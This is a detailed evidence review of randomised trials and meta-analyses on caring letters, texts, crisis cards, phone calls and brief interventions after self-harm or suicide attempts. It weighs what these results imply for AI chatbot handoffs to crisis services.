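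Later papers cite the trial in opposite ways. Stevens and colleagues list it as having found no significant effect on attempts, which is wrong if secondary outcomes count. Wright, Evanson and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Comtois, cite it in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* among the studies suggesting that such messages reduce suicidal thoughts. The trial is most fairly described as failing on the outcomes it was designed to test, but producing a promising result on attempts that another trial would need to confirm. It also weakens the idea, which arose in Newcastle and Sydney, that such messages help only women.

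Other trials have not provided that confirmation. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (Luxton, Smolenski and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit from sending caring emails to military and veteran patients, but the trial recruited too few people to draw a firm conclusion. It recorded no adverse events. On 30 November 2026, UW Medicine announced in *Suicide intervention effort fails in tribal communities* that caring messages had not been effective in a large trial among American Indians and Alaska Natives. This is probably the CARE trial, which had 711 participants at four tribal sites according to DataLookout, a site that copies trial registrations. The organisers designed it to draw on the communities' own strengths and values, so a lack of cultural adaptation does not obviously explain the failure.

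Wright and colleagues are running a trial that should show more about how caring messages work, if they do. They planned to recruit 510 stressed or distressed veterans and service members through social media and assign them to receive 13 texts, to answer repeated short phone surveys during a period each month for a year, or to do both. The surveys ask about suicidal thoughts and whether people feel that they matter to others, so the team can check whether the feeling of mattering changes before the suicidal thoughts do. Participants need not be suicidal and nobody meets them in a clinic, so they are more like general chatbot users than hospital patients are. The team expects to publish in winter 2027.

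### Do replies or phone calls add anything?

None of these trials shows whether it matters that recipients can reply. The Sydney and military trials differed in that respect, but also in country, sex of the participants and outcome. The SPRING trial in Idaho tests the effect of being able to reply by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group gets 25 texts over a year that they cannot answer. Another gets 25 texts that invite an answer, and a follow-up specialist texts back. The third gets a list of resources and encouragement to call 988 if needed, which is roughly what a chatbot now gives a user who mentions suicide. SPRING therefore also tests whether contact adds anything to this kind of referral.

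The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which funds the trial, says the researchers expect both kinds of text to beat usual care and two-way texts to beat one-way texts. Services tend to use one-way texts because they are cheaper and simpler to run. The foundation projects that caring contacts on a large scale could cut annual US suicide deaths by 10% to 20%. That looks optimistic given the results when the Veterans Crisis Line sent letters to its callers, and SPRING, with about 850 participants in three groups, is far too small to test it. The trial can detect a change in its primary outcome, which combines suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but not a change in deaths.

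SPRING's results are not yet public. Tundra Space's copy of the trial registration, *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care*, gives a completion date of 31 March 2026, but the sponsor, the Idaho health system St. Luke's, says follow-up continues through 2026.

The same health system ran a larger trial, SPARC, which compared texts with calls. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Suicide Prevention Among Recipients of Care (SPARC)*, it enrolled 1,520 people aged 12 or over who had screened positive for suicide risk in emergency departments or primary care. Before going home, they were all to make a safety plan with staff, or a simpler plan for support if their risk was low. A safety plan is a written list, in the person's own words, of ways to cope and people to turn to in a crisis. Staff of a suicide prevention hotline then followed up half with structured phone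 calls and the other half with caring texts or emails. Radin, Shaw and colleagues write in the trial's protocol that nobody had compared the two kinds of follow-up before.

SPARC can show whether calls, which take much more staff time, do better than texts. But it has no group that received a plan without any follow-up, so similar results for calls and texts would be as hard to interpret as the similar results for the two signatures on the veterans' letters. The registry entry lists the trial as completed and gives no outcomes, though St. Luke's appears to have published some.

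### Phone calls after a suicide attempt in France

A call takes more staff time than a text, but it lets the caller find out how the person is. Guillaume Vaiva's team in France published the best-known trial of calls in 2006. Staff rang people about a month after a hospital had treated them for a suicide attempt. *Combining Postcards, Crisis Cards, and Telephone Contact Into a Decision-Making Algorithm* (Vaiva, Berrouiguet and colleagues, 2018) cites a six-month repetition rate of 9.6% with calls and 17.6% with usual treatment. It also cites a difference of about ten percentage points over a year between people contacted at one month and the control group. The ten-point figure leaves out people the callers failed to reach. When the team compared everyone in the groups they were randomised to, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

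The 2018 paper reports ALGOS, a trial that tried to match each person to the kind of contact that had seemed to suit people like them. It covered 1,040 people treated for a suicide attempt at 23 French hospitals. Half got usual care, which included a follow-up appointment within two days. For the other half, staff applied these rules as well:

- A person who had attempted suicide for the first time got a crisis card with a phone number that someone answered day and night.
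- A person with earlier attempts got a phone call 10 to 21 days later. The caller offered support, checked whether they were getting the care the hospital had arranged and encouraged them to make use of it.
- If three calls failed, or the person was in crisis or was not following the care plan, staff sent four handwritten postcards over the next months. People in crisis also got an emergency appointment within 24 hours.

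After six months, 12.8% of the algorithm group and 17.2% of the usual-care group had attempted suicide again. The confidence interval for this 4.4-point difference ran from 0.7 points in favour of usual care to 9 points in favour of the algorithm (P = 0.059). When the team statistically estimated outcomes for people lost to follow-up, the figures became 14.5% and 18.6%, and the p-value rose to 0.10. Three people in the algorithm group and eight in the usual-care group died by suicide within 13 months, a difference that could also be due to chance. Vaiva and colleagues had sized the trial to detect the eight-point difference found in their earlier work, so it was likely to miss a benefit half as large. A worthwhile effect is therefore possible but not established.

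The team did find a significant difference in a combined outcome, which counted anyone who attempted suicide or dropped out of contact with the researchers. At 13 months, this was 30.8% of the algorithm group and 38.1% of the other group. However, dropouts accounted for 24 of the 36-person difference, and suicide attempts for only 12. People who have been getting calls and cards from a hospital may be more willing to answer when its researchers ring, which would reduce dropouts without making anyone safer.

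*Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019) also reports a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only the people for whom staff followed the trial's rules. This analysis looks better for the algorithm, with 10.2% of its group attempting suicide again compared with 15.2% of the other group (P = 0.022). Messiah and colleagues take this contrast as a reason to look beyond intention-to-treat results. But the exclusions could produce an apparent benefit by themselves. The analysis dropped 32 people from the algorithm group and six from the other. Judging from the percentages, about 11 of the 32 and about three of the six had attempted suicide again. That is about a third of the people dropped from the algorithm group, compared with about an eighth of the group as a whole.

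A plausible cause of this imbalance is that staff could only break the algorithm's rules in the group that had an algorithm, for example by giving a card to someone who should have got a call. They also had more reason in that group to find out later that someone's history was worse than the records showed. The researchers found 13 people in the algorithm group who had too many earlier attempts to be eligible, but only two in the other group, although chance should have divided such people about evenly. As with the card in Kaohsiung, the exclusions make the intervention look better, so the intention-to-treat result is more reliable.

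The calls were more useful for identifying who was at risk. Callers reached 155 of the 230 people they were meant to ring, or 67%. Among those reached, Messiah and colleagues found that 42% of people who were in crisis or not following their care plan attempted suicide again within about 13 months, compared with 23% of the rest. Of the people who never picked up, 17% attempted suicide again, which suggests that not answering three calls was not in itself a sign of danger. Still, knowing who was at risk was not enough to prevent further attempts. Among all people with earlier attempts, 28.3% of both the algorithm group and the usual-care group tried again over the same period.

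The American ED-SAFE study (2017), often cited as evidence for calls, did not randomise patients. Its emergency departments gave usual care in the first period, screened all patients for suicide risk in the second, and added a brief intervention with follow-up calls in the third. Fewer patients attempted suicide in the third period than in the first. But every department went through the periods in the same order, so the comparison is between different years. The difference could therefore reflect other improvements in care, or wider screening that brought in lower-risk patients whom staff had previously missed.

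### An hour with a clinician, then months of contact

*Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues, 2008) reports a World Health Organization trial at five sites, in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. The researchers randomised 1,867 people whom emergency departments had treated for a suicide attempt. Half got the local standard of care, which typically meant that staff treated the injury or poisoning and sent the patient home without psychiatric help. The other half also had a one-hour session about suicidal behaviour, alternatives to it and where to find help. A doctor, nurse or psychologist then phoned or visited them nine times over 18 months, including five times in the first 11 weeks. This intervention is only loosely light-touch, since the session alone takes longer than most helpline calls.

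By 18 months, 2 of the 872 people followed up in the contact group had died by suicide (0.2%), compared with 18 of 827 in the other group (2.2%). That is one fewer death for about every 51 people in the contact group, a larger effect on deaths than Motto reported for his letters.

Lost participants and misclassified deaths could both have distorted this result. The team lost track of 118 people in the usual-care group and 50 in the contact group. That alone is unlikely to explain the result, because cancelling the difference would require about 16 suicides among the missing 50 and none among the missing 118. Misclassified deaths are a greater concern, because the team relied mostly on relatives, who may hide a suicide, and official records were not available at every site. The contact group had nine deaths from other causes, compared with four in the usual-care group. If five of those nine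 were really suicides, the count would be 7 against 18, still a substantial difference. Counting deaths from any cause avoids the misclassification problem, and gives 11 deaths with contact and 22 without (P = 0.037).

A later report from the trial found no corresponding fall in repeat suicide attempts. This is odd, because deaths could then have fallen ninefold only if each attempt had become far less likely to kill. Differences in how the researchers asked about attempts may have hidden a real fall. They asked the contact group about new attempts at each of its nine follow-ups, but asked the usual-care group only once, after 18 months, and that group may have forgotten or withheld more. Alternatively, the trial may overstate the effect on deaths, which is likely to some degree with a result based on 20 suicides. It is reasonable to believe that the intervention saved lives but to doubt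 that it prevented nine in ten suicides.

Few people in either group used professional psychological services (5.7% with contact and 5.0% without), so the contacts probably did not work by getting people into treatment. Fleischmann and colleagues think the contacts acted as a "temporary artificial social support network" for people who lacked a real one. As in the Tehran postcard trial, the control group received almost no aftercare, so people who already have help might gain much less.

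Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, tested a similar combination among people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or had thoughts of suicide with some intent to act. The researchers randomised 800 people and followed the 655 who were released into the community. Both groups had a year of monitoring, with referral in an emergency. The intervention group also made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who was to phone them at least four times in the six months after their release.

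In the year after release, the intervention group had 42% fewer suicide events per person than the other group (rate ratio 0.58, interval 0.45 to 0.78). These events included attempts, preparations for an attempt and hospital stays because of suicide risk. The rate ratio for attempts alone was 0.45. Similar shares of the two groups had at least one event (54.7% of the intervention group and 53.4% of the other), and the first event came no later in the intervention group. The difference was among people with very many events. In the intervention group, 12 people (3.5%) had ten or more, compared with 27 (8.6%) in the other group.

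This makes three trials with the same pattern.

| Trial | Events per person, as a ratio | At least one event, with intervention | At least one event, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcards in Newcastle, one year | 0.55 | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Automated texts in Sydney, two years | 0.78 | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Safety plan and calls after jail, one year | 0.58 | 54.7% | 53.4% |

Chance could have put too many heavy repeaters into the comparison group in any one trial, as it apparently did in Christchurch, but it is less likely to have done so in all three. The jail trial is the most convincing because the groups had similar histories at the start (medians of eight and nine earlier events) and the analysis adjusted for them. In Christchurch, the same kind of adjustment removed the effect. Weinstock and colleagues also capped the highest counts at the 95th percentile to check whether a few extreme cases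 had driven their result, and it held. This was a mild check, because about 6% of all participants had ten or more events, so the cap was at least ten.

ALGOS did not show this pattern, as the number of attempts per person did not differ significantly between groups. But it excluded anyone with four or more attempts in the previous three years, the people in whom the other trials saw a change. Contact probably leads some people who harm themselves very often to do so less, but there is little sign that it stops many people from harming themselves altogether. For a chatbot company, the share of users who harm themselves after a handoff could therefore stay the same even if the handoff were doing some good.

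It is unclear which part of the jail intervention worked. Of the people assigned to it, 98% made the safety plan and 86% took at least one call, but only 27% completed the four or more calls the team had aimed for. The plan may have accounted for most of the effect, or two calls from a familiar clinician may be enough. The researchers tested whether the effect came from more use of treatment, better coping with suicidal urges or a stronger sense of belonging, but each explained less than a tenth of it on its own.

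### Crisis cards

A crisis card lists whom to call in an emergency, and the patient decides whether to call. Unless they do, it involves less human contact than any other intervention in this section. It is the closest older equivalent of the helpline number that chatbots show, but a clinician hands over the card after treating the patient, and the number usually reaches a hospital where the patient is already known. A chatbot gives the number of a service that has had no contact with the user.

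The idea of a crisis card comes from Bristol, where H. G. Morgan's team published a trial of a "green card" in 1993. The card gave people who had harmed themselves for the first time a way to reach a psychiatrist at any hour. Fewer of the people given the card harmed themselves again, but the trial was small and the difference could have been due to chance. A larger Bristol trial, which Evans and colleagues published in 1999, also included people who had harmed themselves before. The card made no clear difference overall, though people with a first episode seemed to do somewhat better with it and people with earlier episodes seemed to do worse. Researchers have since worried that a phone number could harm the people at highest risk. The team published a 12-month follow-up in 2005.

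There is reason to doubt this finding. If a card has no effect on anyone, splitting the participants into two groups will often make it appear to help one group and harm the other, because the two results must roughly cancel out. The first Bristol trial can't show whether the difference is real, since it included only first episodes. The French researchers still used the finding when designing ALGOS, so they gave cards only to people with a first attempt.

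ALGOS therefore partly tests both halves of the claim. Among people who had attempted suicide for the first time, Messiah and colleagues found that 6.2% of those given a card tried again within six months, compared with 13.3% of those without one (relative risk 0.46, interval 0.25 to 0.85). After 13 months, the figures were 9.8% and 19.5%. This is the best evidence that a card helps anyone, but the researchers looked for it only after a disappointing main result. They also removed from the card group 18 people whom staff had wrongly taken for first-time attempters, six of whom had tried again. If those 18 are included, the six-month figure for the card group rises to 8.2%, and the difference from 13.3% is no longer statistically significant. Including them better reflects what a hospital could expect, because staff can only give cards to people they believe to be first-time attempters.

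Those 18 people are also the only ones in ALGOS who had earlier attempts and got a card. Six of them attempted suicide again within six months. Among all people with earlier attempts who got usual care, 21% did, and at that rate about four of the 18 would have tried again anyway. A difference of two people is almost no evidence about whether the card did harm. Messiah and colleagues report a relative risk of 2.58, but they compare the 18 with a group in which 12.9% tried again, made up of people with earlier attempts whom callers had already reached and found to be well and following their care plan.

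ALGOS also does not clearly show that contact works differently for people with a first attempt than for people with earlier ones. The relative risk was 0.46 in the first group and 0.84 in the second, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10. The first group got a card and the second got a call or postcards, so even a clear difference would not show that the patients' history caused it.

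The evidence that a card harms people with earlier self-harm therefore comes from a single subgroup in one trial. It is too weak to justify withholding a phone number from anyone, but it should not be ignored, because no later trial has randomised enough of these people to rule out harm. A rule based on a person's history would also be hard to apply. In ALGOS, trained staff who saw patients in person wrongly classed 18 of 232 people with earlier attempts as having none, and a chatbot usually has only the information the user chooses to type.

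## What the pooled results show

Few of these trials were large enough to give a firm answer alone, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis averages an effect measure, such as the odds ratio, across trials, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. This reduces the influence of chance but does not remove flaws that the trials share. For example, if people who received kind messages tend to hide later attempts, both the individual results and the average will look too favourable.

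Two large meta-analyses appeared three days apart in March 2026, and their results seem to conflict. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) concluded that brief interventions reduce repeat suicide attempts. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction in repeat self-harm, but fewer suicides in the long run among people who received brief contact.

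### Do fewer people harm themselves again?

Homan and colleagues found 36 randomised trials with more than 9,000 participants. In the 23 trials they could pool for repeat attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the intervention (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.54 to 0.95), over an average of ten months. The result did not depend on any single trial, since the ratio stayed between 0.68 and 0.78 and remained significant when the researchers left out each trial in turn. Suicidal thoughts also eased slightly, by a fifth of a standard deviation, which means about 58% of the control group would have had worse suicidal thoughts than the average person who got an intervention. This effect shrank over time.

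The result for attempts is less certain if some trials are missing. Publication bias arises when researchers do not publish disappointing results, and small trials are the easiest to leave unpublished. If the small trials in a meta-analysis show larger benefits than the big ones, some unfavourable small trials may be missing. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many and adds imaginary trials to balance the results. Here it added four, which moved the odds ratio to 0.84 (interval 0.61 to 1.15), and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

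Homan and colleagues give this correction little weight, because the method is unstable when trials differ a lot and a separate test found no clear sign of bias (P = 0.14). That is reasonable, although such tests can easily miss bias among 23 trials. Roncete and colleagues also found that smaller trials had larger effects on self-harm after 6 to 12 months. Among the trials of letters, cards and calls published by 2015, the pooled ratio was 0.52 in trials at high risk of bias and 0.92 in the others. The true ratio for attempts may well be closer to 0.84 than to 0.72.

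Many of the trials Homan and colleagues pooled were also not light-touch. Seventeen of the 36 tested brief psychotherapy, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes each. Eleven tested remote contact such as calls, letters and cards. Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate of the effect of remote contact on attempts, saying that no eligible trials were available. This conflicts with the paper's own lists, which include ten of those eleven trials, ALGOS and the card trial in Kaohsiung among them, with the trials that aimed to reduce repeat attempts.

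The published breakdown covers nine trials of brief psychotherapy, with a ratio of 0.75, and four that combined therapy with contact, with a ratio of 0.96, neither of which was significant. Since both ratios are less favourable than the overall 0.72, the other ten trials, most of which tested remote contact, must on average have done slightly better. *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a Mental Elf commentary on the review, concludes from it that the evidence is strongest for psychotherapy and weaker for simple contact. The published figures for attempts don't support that ranking, and only psychotherapy had enough trials to pool for suicidal thoughts.

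Even so, 0.72 is not an estimate for caring contacts, because the review leaves out Motto's letters, the postcards in Newcastle and Tehran, and Comtois's texts to soldiers. It included only trials of adults aged 18 to 65 who had sought treatment after a suicide attempt, with explicit or implicit evidence that they had meant to die. Motto and Comtois did not require a suicide attempt, and the Newcastle and Tehran trials enrolled people who had poisoned themselves whether or not they had meant to die.

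The rule left room for judgement, because evidence of intent could be implicit. Homan and colleagues did include the first Bristol green card trial and several others that recruited people after self-harm. They did not pool deaths, so the World Health Organization trial, which had a striking result on suicides, is one of the 36 but is not in the pooled figures.

Roncete and colleagues included 60 trials with 22,654 participants of any age who had come to a clinical service after self-harm, with or without suicidal intent. Treatment had to begin within a month because they wanted to cover the most dangerous period. American data suggest that the risk of suicide is about ten times as high in the first month after self-harm as in the following eleven months. The table shows their results for self-harm beside those for attempts.

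| Meta-analysis | Outcome and period | Trials | Odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | Repeat attempt, ten months on average | 23 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| The same, with trim-and-fill | Repeat attempt, ten months on average | 23 + 4 imputed | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15) |
| Roncete and colleagues | Any repeat self-harm, up to 6 months | 18 | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |
| The same | Any repeat self-harm, 6 to 12 months | 25 | 0.86 (0.71 to 1.04) |
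| The same | Any repeat self-harm, over 12 months | 7 | 0.77 (0.53 to 1.12) |

All the estimates favour the intervention, and their intervals overlap widely, but the two teams reach different conclusions. They disagree mainly about whether the effect is distinguishable from zero, and several of their choices contributed to this disagreement.

One difference between the reviews was whom they included and what they counted. Homan and colleagues studied people who had attempted suicide and asked whether they tried again. Roncete and colleagues counted any new self-harm, and 65% of their trials enrolled people regardless of suicidal intent. If a phone call helps someone through a suicidal crisis but does little for someone who cuts themselves to relieve distress, combining the two groups will dilute the effect. Roncete and colleagues found some support for this. In their analysis for 6 to 12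 months, trials that required suicidal intent had an odds ratio 43% lower than the other trials. But they tested eight trial characteristics across three periods and found two significant associations, when about one would be expected by chance. The association with intent was also absent in the earlier and later periods.

Roncete and colleagues also split the follow-up into three periods, which left fewer trials in each, whereas Homan and colleagues took one result per trial. The Roncete analysis used the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which usually widens a confidence interval to allow for uncertainty about how much the trials truly differ. The adjustment probably matters little here, because with as many as 23 trials it would widen the interval around 0.72 only slightly, to roughly 0.53 to 0.97.

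Earlier reviews mostly agreed with Homan and colleagues. According to the editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, Inagaki and colleagues found that active contact after an emergency visit reduced further attempts. Doupnik and colleagues (2020) found the same for single sessions with follow-up care, which also led more people into treatment. *Interventions for People Who Have Attempted Suicide and Their Family Members* (Gore, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a significant fall in attempts with aftercare. These reviews draw on many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Homan and colleagues could not confirm that more people entered treatment. Their odds ratio for reaching mental health services was 2.25, but it came from six very different trials and fell to 1.09 after correcting for missing trials.

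The eleven trials of letters, cards and calls alone that were available by 2015 give an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.74 to 1.04) for any repeat self-harm or attempt. This is close to Roncete and colleagues' results and Homan and colleagues' corrected figure. A reasonable central estimate is that brief contact lowers the odds by about 15%, though it may have no effect. In high-income countries the ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.80 to 1.12), perhaps because usual care there already includes some follow-up.

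### Where the lower suicide rate comes from

The long-term result for deaths looks much stronger. In seven trials of brief contact that followed people for more than a year, Roncete and colleagues found an odds ratio for suicide of 0.34 (interval 0.15 to 0.79). This estimate is based on 56 suicides, 13 among people who received contact and 43 among those who did not. Most of the suicides occurred in four of the trials.

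| Trial | Suicides with contact | Suicides without |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization, five countries | 2 | 18 |
| ALGOS, France | 3 | 8 |
| Automated texts, Sydney | 0 | 4 |
| Postcards, Newcastle | 5 | 6 |
| Tehran, Switzerland and French Polynesia (the remainder) | 3 | 7 |
| All seven | 13 | 43 |

The World Health Organization trial, whose control group got almost no aftercare, accounts for 16 of the 30 fewer deaths among people who were contacted. The finding doesn't depend on that trial alone, because the other trials combined had 11 suicides among people who were contacted and 25 among those who weren't, in groups of similar size. If those trials are treated as one large trial, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time if contact did nothing.

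The pooled result depends on which deaths and which trials are counted. According to the table, the contact groups of the last three trials had at most three suicides combined. Roncete and colleagues therefore cannot have counted all seven deaths in the Tehran trial's card group (the other group had two), perhaps because some were not suicides or fell outside the period they used. Counting all nine as suicides would narrow the remaining gap considerably. The entry rule also excludes Motto's trial, in which the early advantage had narrowed by the fifth year. An older pool of five trials, including Motto's, contained 72 suicides and gave a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.38.

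Roncete and colleagues suggest that contact may take time to work, because they saw no benefit in the first year. The odds ratio for suicide was 1.23 in the first six months and 0.98 between six and twelve months, both with wide intervals. But of the seven trials in the long-term analysis, only the one in Tehran also contributed to the result for 6 to 12 months, and none contributed to the earlier one. Comparing these results therefore cannot show that an effect grew over time in the same people.

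The contrast between deaths and self-harm has a similar cause. The two long-term analyses each contain seven trials and share six of them. The World Health Organization trial appears only in the analysis of deaths, although it also measured repeat attempts. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* reports that the trial found no overall effect on repeat attempts, with large differences between sites. Including that result in the self-harm analysis would have made the contrast between the two outcomes even larger.

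*Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide*, a review with a broader scope, found the same split, with a risk ratio of 0.48 for suicide (interval 0.27 to 0.85) and 0.88 for attempts (0.73 to 1.07). Contact might make later attempts less dangerous, for example by leading people to call for help sooner after an overdose, but no trial has shown this. Selective reporting could also produce the split, because researchers are more likely to publish a large difference in deaths than a result of one death in each group.

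The confidence interval around 0.34 also gives a limited idea of what would happen elsewhere. Roncete and colleagues' prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in a new setting, ran from 0.07 to 1.62. When they added trials with no suicides in either group, the odds ratio became 0.50, with a narrower confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.73. Trials with no deaths should hardly make the estimate more precise, and a conventional interval that narrow would need at least 110 suicides, about twice as many as there were. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment is usually cautious, but it can give misleadingly narrow intervals when trial results happen to agree closely, and adding half an imaginary death to each group makes trials with no deaths agree. Their estimate for problem-solving therapy, which appeared to halve suicides after 6 to 12 months, also has an implausibly narrow interval.

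Brief contact after self-harm probably prevents some suicides, at least where people would otherwise get little care, but the evidence is too limited to support a figure of two-thirds.

### From odds ratios to numbers of people

Converting these ratios into numbers of people requires a starting risk. Among the veterans who had called a crisis line and were sent letters, 7.7% attempted suicide within a year. Suppose an intervention with an odds ratio of 0.72 were offered to people who would have that risk without it:

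1. The odds without the intervention are 0.077/0.923, or 0.0834.
2. The odds with it are 0.0834 × 0.72, or 0.0601.
3. Converted back to a risk, this is 0.0601/1.0601, or 5.67%.
4. The difference is 7.70% − 5.67%, or 2.03 percentage points.
5. The number needed to treat is 1/0.0203, or about 49.

The same calculation for other levels of risk, and for the ratio corrected for missing trials, gives these numbers.

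| Risk of an attempt within a year | People per attempt prevented, ratio 0.72 | People per attempt prevented, ratio 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 49 | 87 |
| 1% | 360 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 6,300 |

The figure of 49 is uncertain even if no trials are missing, because the ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 30 and 280 people. The interval for the corrected ratio includes a possible increase in attempts with the intervention.

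The risk level of the people a system flags therefore matters far more than whether the true odds ratio is 0.72 or 0.84. If everyone offered help received a fifteen-minute call, preventing one attempt would take about 12 hours of staff time at a risk of 7.7%, 90 hours at 1% and 900 hours at 0.1%. An automated text could be worth sending even at the lowest risk if it works and does no harm. Both are assumptions, because the pooled trials enrolled people who had recently attempted suicide or harmed themselves, and nobody knows whether the same odds ratio would apply to people at a hundredth of their risk.

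More people would have to be offered contact to prevent one death. Roncete and colleagues cite a US rate of 439 suicides per 100,000 people in the year after self-harm. At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.34 would mean one fewer suicide for about every 350 people offered contact. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.79, it would mean one fewer for about every 1,100.

### One contact, a series, or contact with counselling

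The pooled evidence is weakest for single contacts, which is what a handoff usually involves. Homan and colleagues write that brief interventions can reduce repeat attempts "even when delivered in a single session", but they did not pool single-contact trials. They compared interventions of one to four sessions with interventions of six to twelve and found no significant difference, possibly because they had too few trials to detect one.

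The individual trials give little reason for confidence. The summary of the trials lists four tests of a single remote contact: the Bristol green card, the Kaohsiung card, and the French phone calls made one month and three months after an attempt. It classes only the one-month call as effective, and that benefit was not significant when the French team analysed all participants in the groups they were randomised to. The Kaohsiung card also came at the end of three months of case management. Doupnik and colleagues' result for single sessions covers sessions with follow-up care, so it can't show what a session does without that care.

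A series of contacts has better support. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023) is the closest pooled test of Motto's idea. It covers six randomised trials with 6,218 participants in four countries. People who got caring contacts were less likely to attempt suicide within a year. The one-year results for suicide deaths, and for emergency visits or hospital stays, were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. The trial among American Indians and Alaska Natives, which found caring messages ineffective, came later and is in none of these meta-analyses. Including it would probably make the pooled benefit smaller.

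Contact also seems to reduce the number of times people harm themselves. Pooling the postcard trials in Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran gives 373 repeat episodes with postcards and 678 without, a rate ratio of 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.80). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newcastle supplied 70% of the episodes and a small group of women there accounted for nearly all of the difference. The Christchurch figures also appear to be raw counts, and adjusting for earlier visits removed the effect in that trial. The later trials in Sydney and in American jails are better evidence than this pooled ratio that contact reduces repeat episodes.

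Contact combined with counselling has the best evidence on deaths, nearly all of it from the World Health Organization trial. The evidence on attempts is contradictory. The four trials of combined treatment that Homan and colleagues pooled all tested versions of the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program, which consists of three or four therapy sessions and, typically, six follow-up letters or other contacts. The original Swiss trial reported an 80% lower risk of another attempt. A later independent trial did not reproduce this, and two others compared the programme with another active treatment, which makes a benefit harder to detect. The pooled odds ratio is 0.96, with an interval from 0.28 to 3.32, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. Counselling in the World Health Organization trial lasted only one hour, but that is still several times longer than the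 conversation most AI handoffs would lead to.

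## Studies in which software or a questionnaire chose whom to contact

Most people in the trials so far had come to a hospital or clinic in a crisis, where staff invited them to take part. An AI system instead selects people automatically, often when they have not asked for help. A few studies have tested human contact that begins this way. Only one of them randomised people to be contacted or not and then counted self-harm, and its results were discouraging.

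### Messages to outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts

That trial took place in four American health systems whose patients routinely fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. The last item asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, used software to search the records for adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and who used their health system's online messaging. They randomised 18,882 of these patients between 2015 and 2018.

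The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes a modified Zelen design, in which researchers randomise people before asking for their consent. The team did not contact people assigned to usual care. Almost everyone else received a message that expressed concern and offered one of two programmes, which they could decline or ignore. The intention-to-treat analysis therefore measured the effect of offering a programme to everyone the trigger selected. A chatbot company would need to know this effect before adding a handoff.

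In the care management programme, a care manager periodically checked each participant's suicide risk, recommended follow-up care and encouraged them to take it up. The skills training programme taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment that reduces repeat self-harm when people attend full individual and group sessions. In this programme, participants watched online videos instead, and a coach sent messages encouraging them to practise. Both programmes lasted up to a year, ran mostly through online messages and were offered in addition to any care participants already had.

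*Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021), a talk about the trial, describes up to three rounds of invitations over eight weeks, but most people never took part.

| | Care management (6,230 people) | Skills training (6,227 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Never replied | 44.3% | 44.6% |
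| Took part at some point | 30.9% | 38.8% |
| Still taking part after 3 months | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Still taking part after 9 months | 16.8% | 1.9% |

*Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2022) reports that over 18 months, 3.27% of people offered care management, 3.92% of people offered skills training and 3.10% of people in usual care harmed themselves. Care management made no detectable difference (hazard ratio 1.07, 97.5% interval 0.84 to 1.37). Self-harm was significantly more common with skills training (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% interval 1.02 to 1.64), with about one more person harming themselves for every 120 offered the programme. The researchers used 97.5% intervals instead of the usual 95% because they made two comparisons.

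The interval for care management excludes an effect as large as the pooled odds ratio of 0.72 for repeat suicide attempts, but just includes the more cautious estimate of about 0.85. It is also compatible with a real benefit among the 31% who took part. If care management had halved their risk and done nothing for the others, the risk in the whole group would have fallen by about 15%, which is just inside the interval. However, the programme's main purpose was to get people into better care, and it did not change how much they used other mental health services.

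### Why did self-harm rise in the skills training group?

The increase could be due to chance. If skills training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 2% of the time.

Another possibility is that people with a coach were more likely to go to hospital after hurting themselves, or to admit that they had done it on purpose. The records would then show more self-harm even if no more had taken place. Simon and colleagues planned two checks for this. They looked separately at self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, since people have less choice about seeking care when an injury is severe. The hazard ratio was 1.34, so the difference did not shrink. They also added injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as self-harm, and the ratio fell to 1.17. This might mean that labelling explains part of the difference, but including accidents would move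 the ratio towards 1 anyway. Neither ratio was significant by itself. Differences in recording probably don't explain most of the increase.

The researchers suggest that some people "may have been dissatisfied with these limited interventions and become more discouraged", as quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. In both programmes, the people who took part but stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm. About 1,650 people did so in skills training and about 315 in care management, so if a disappointing start does harm, skills training would have done more of it.

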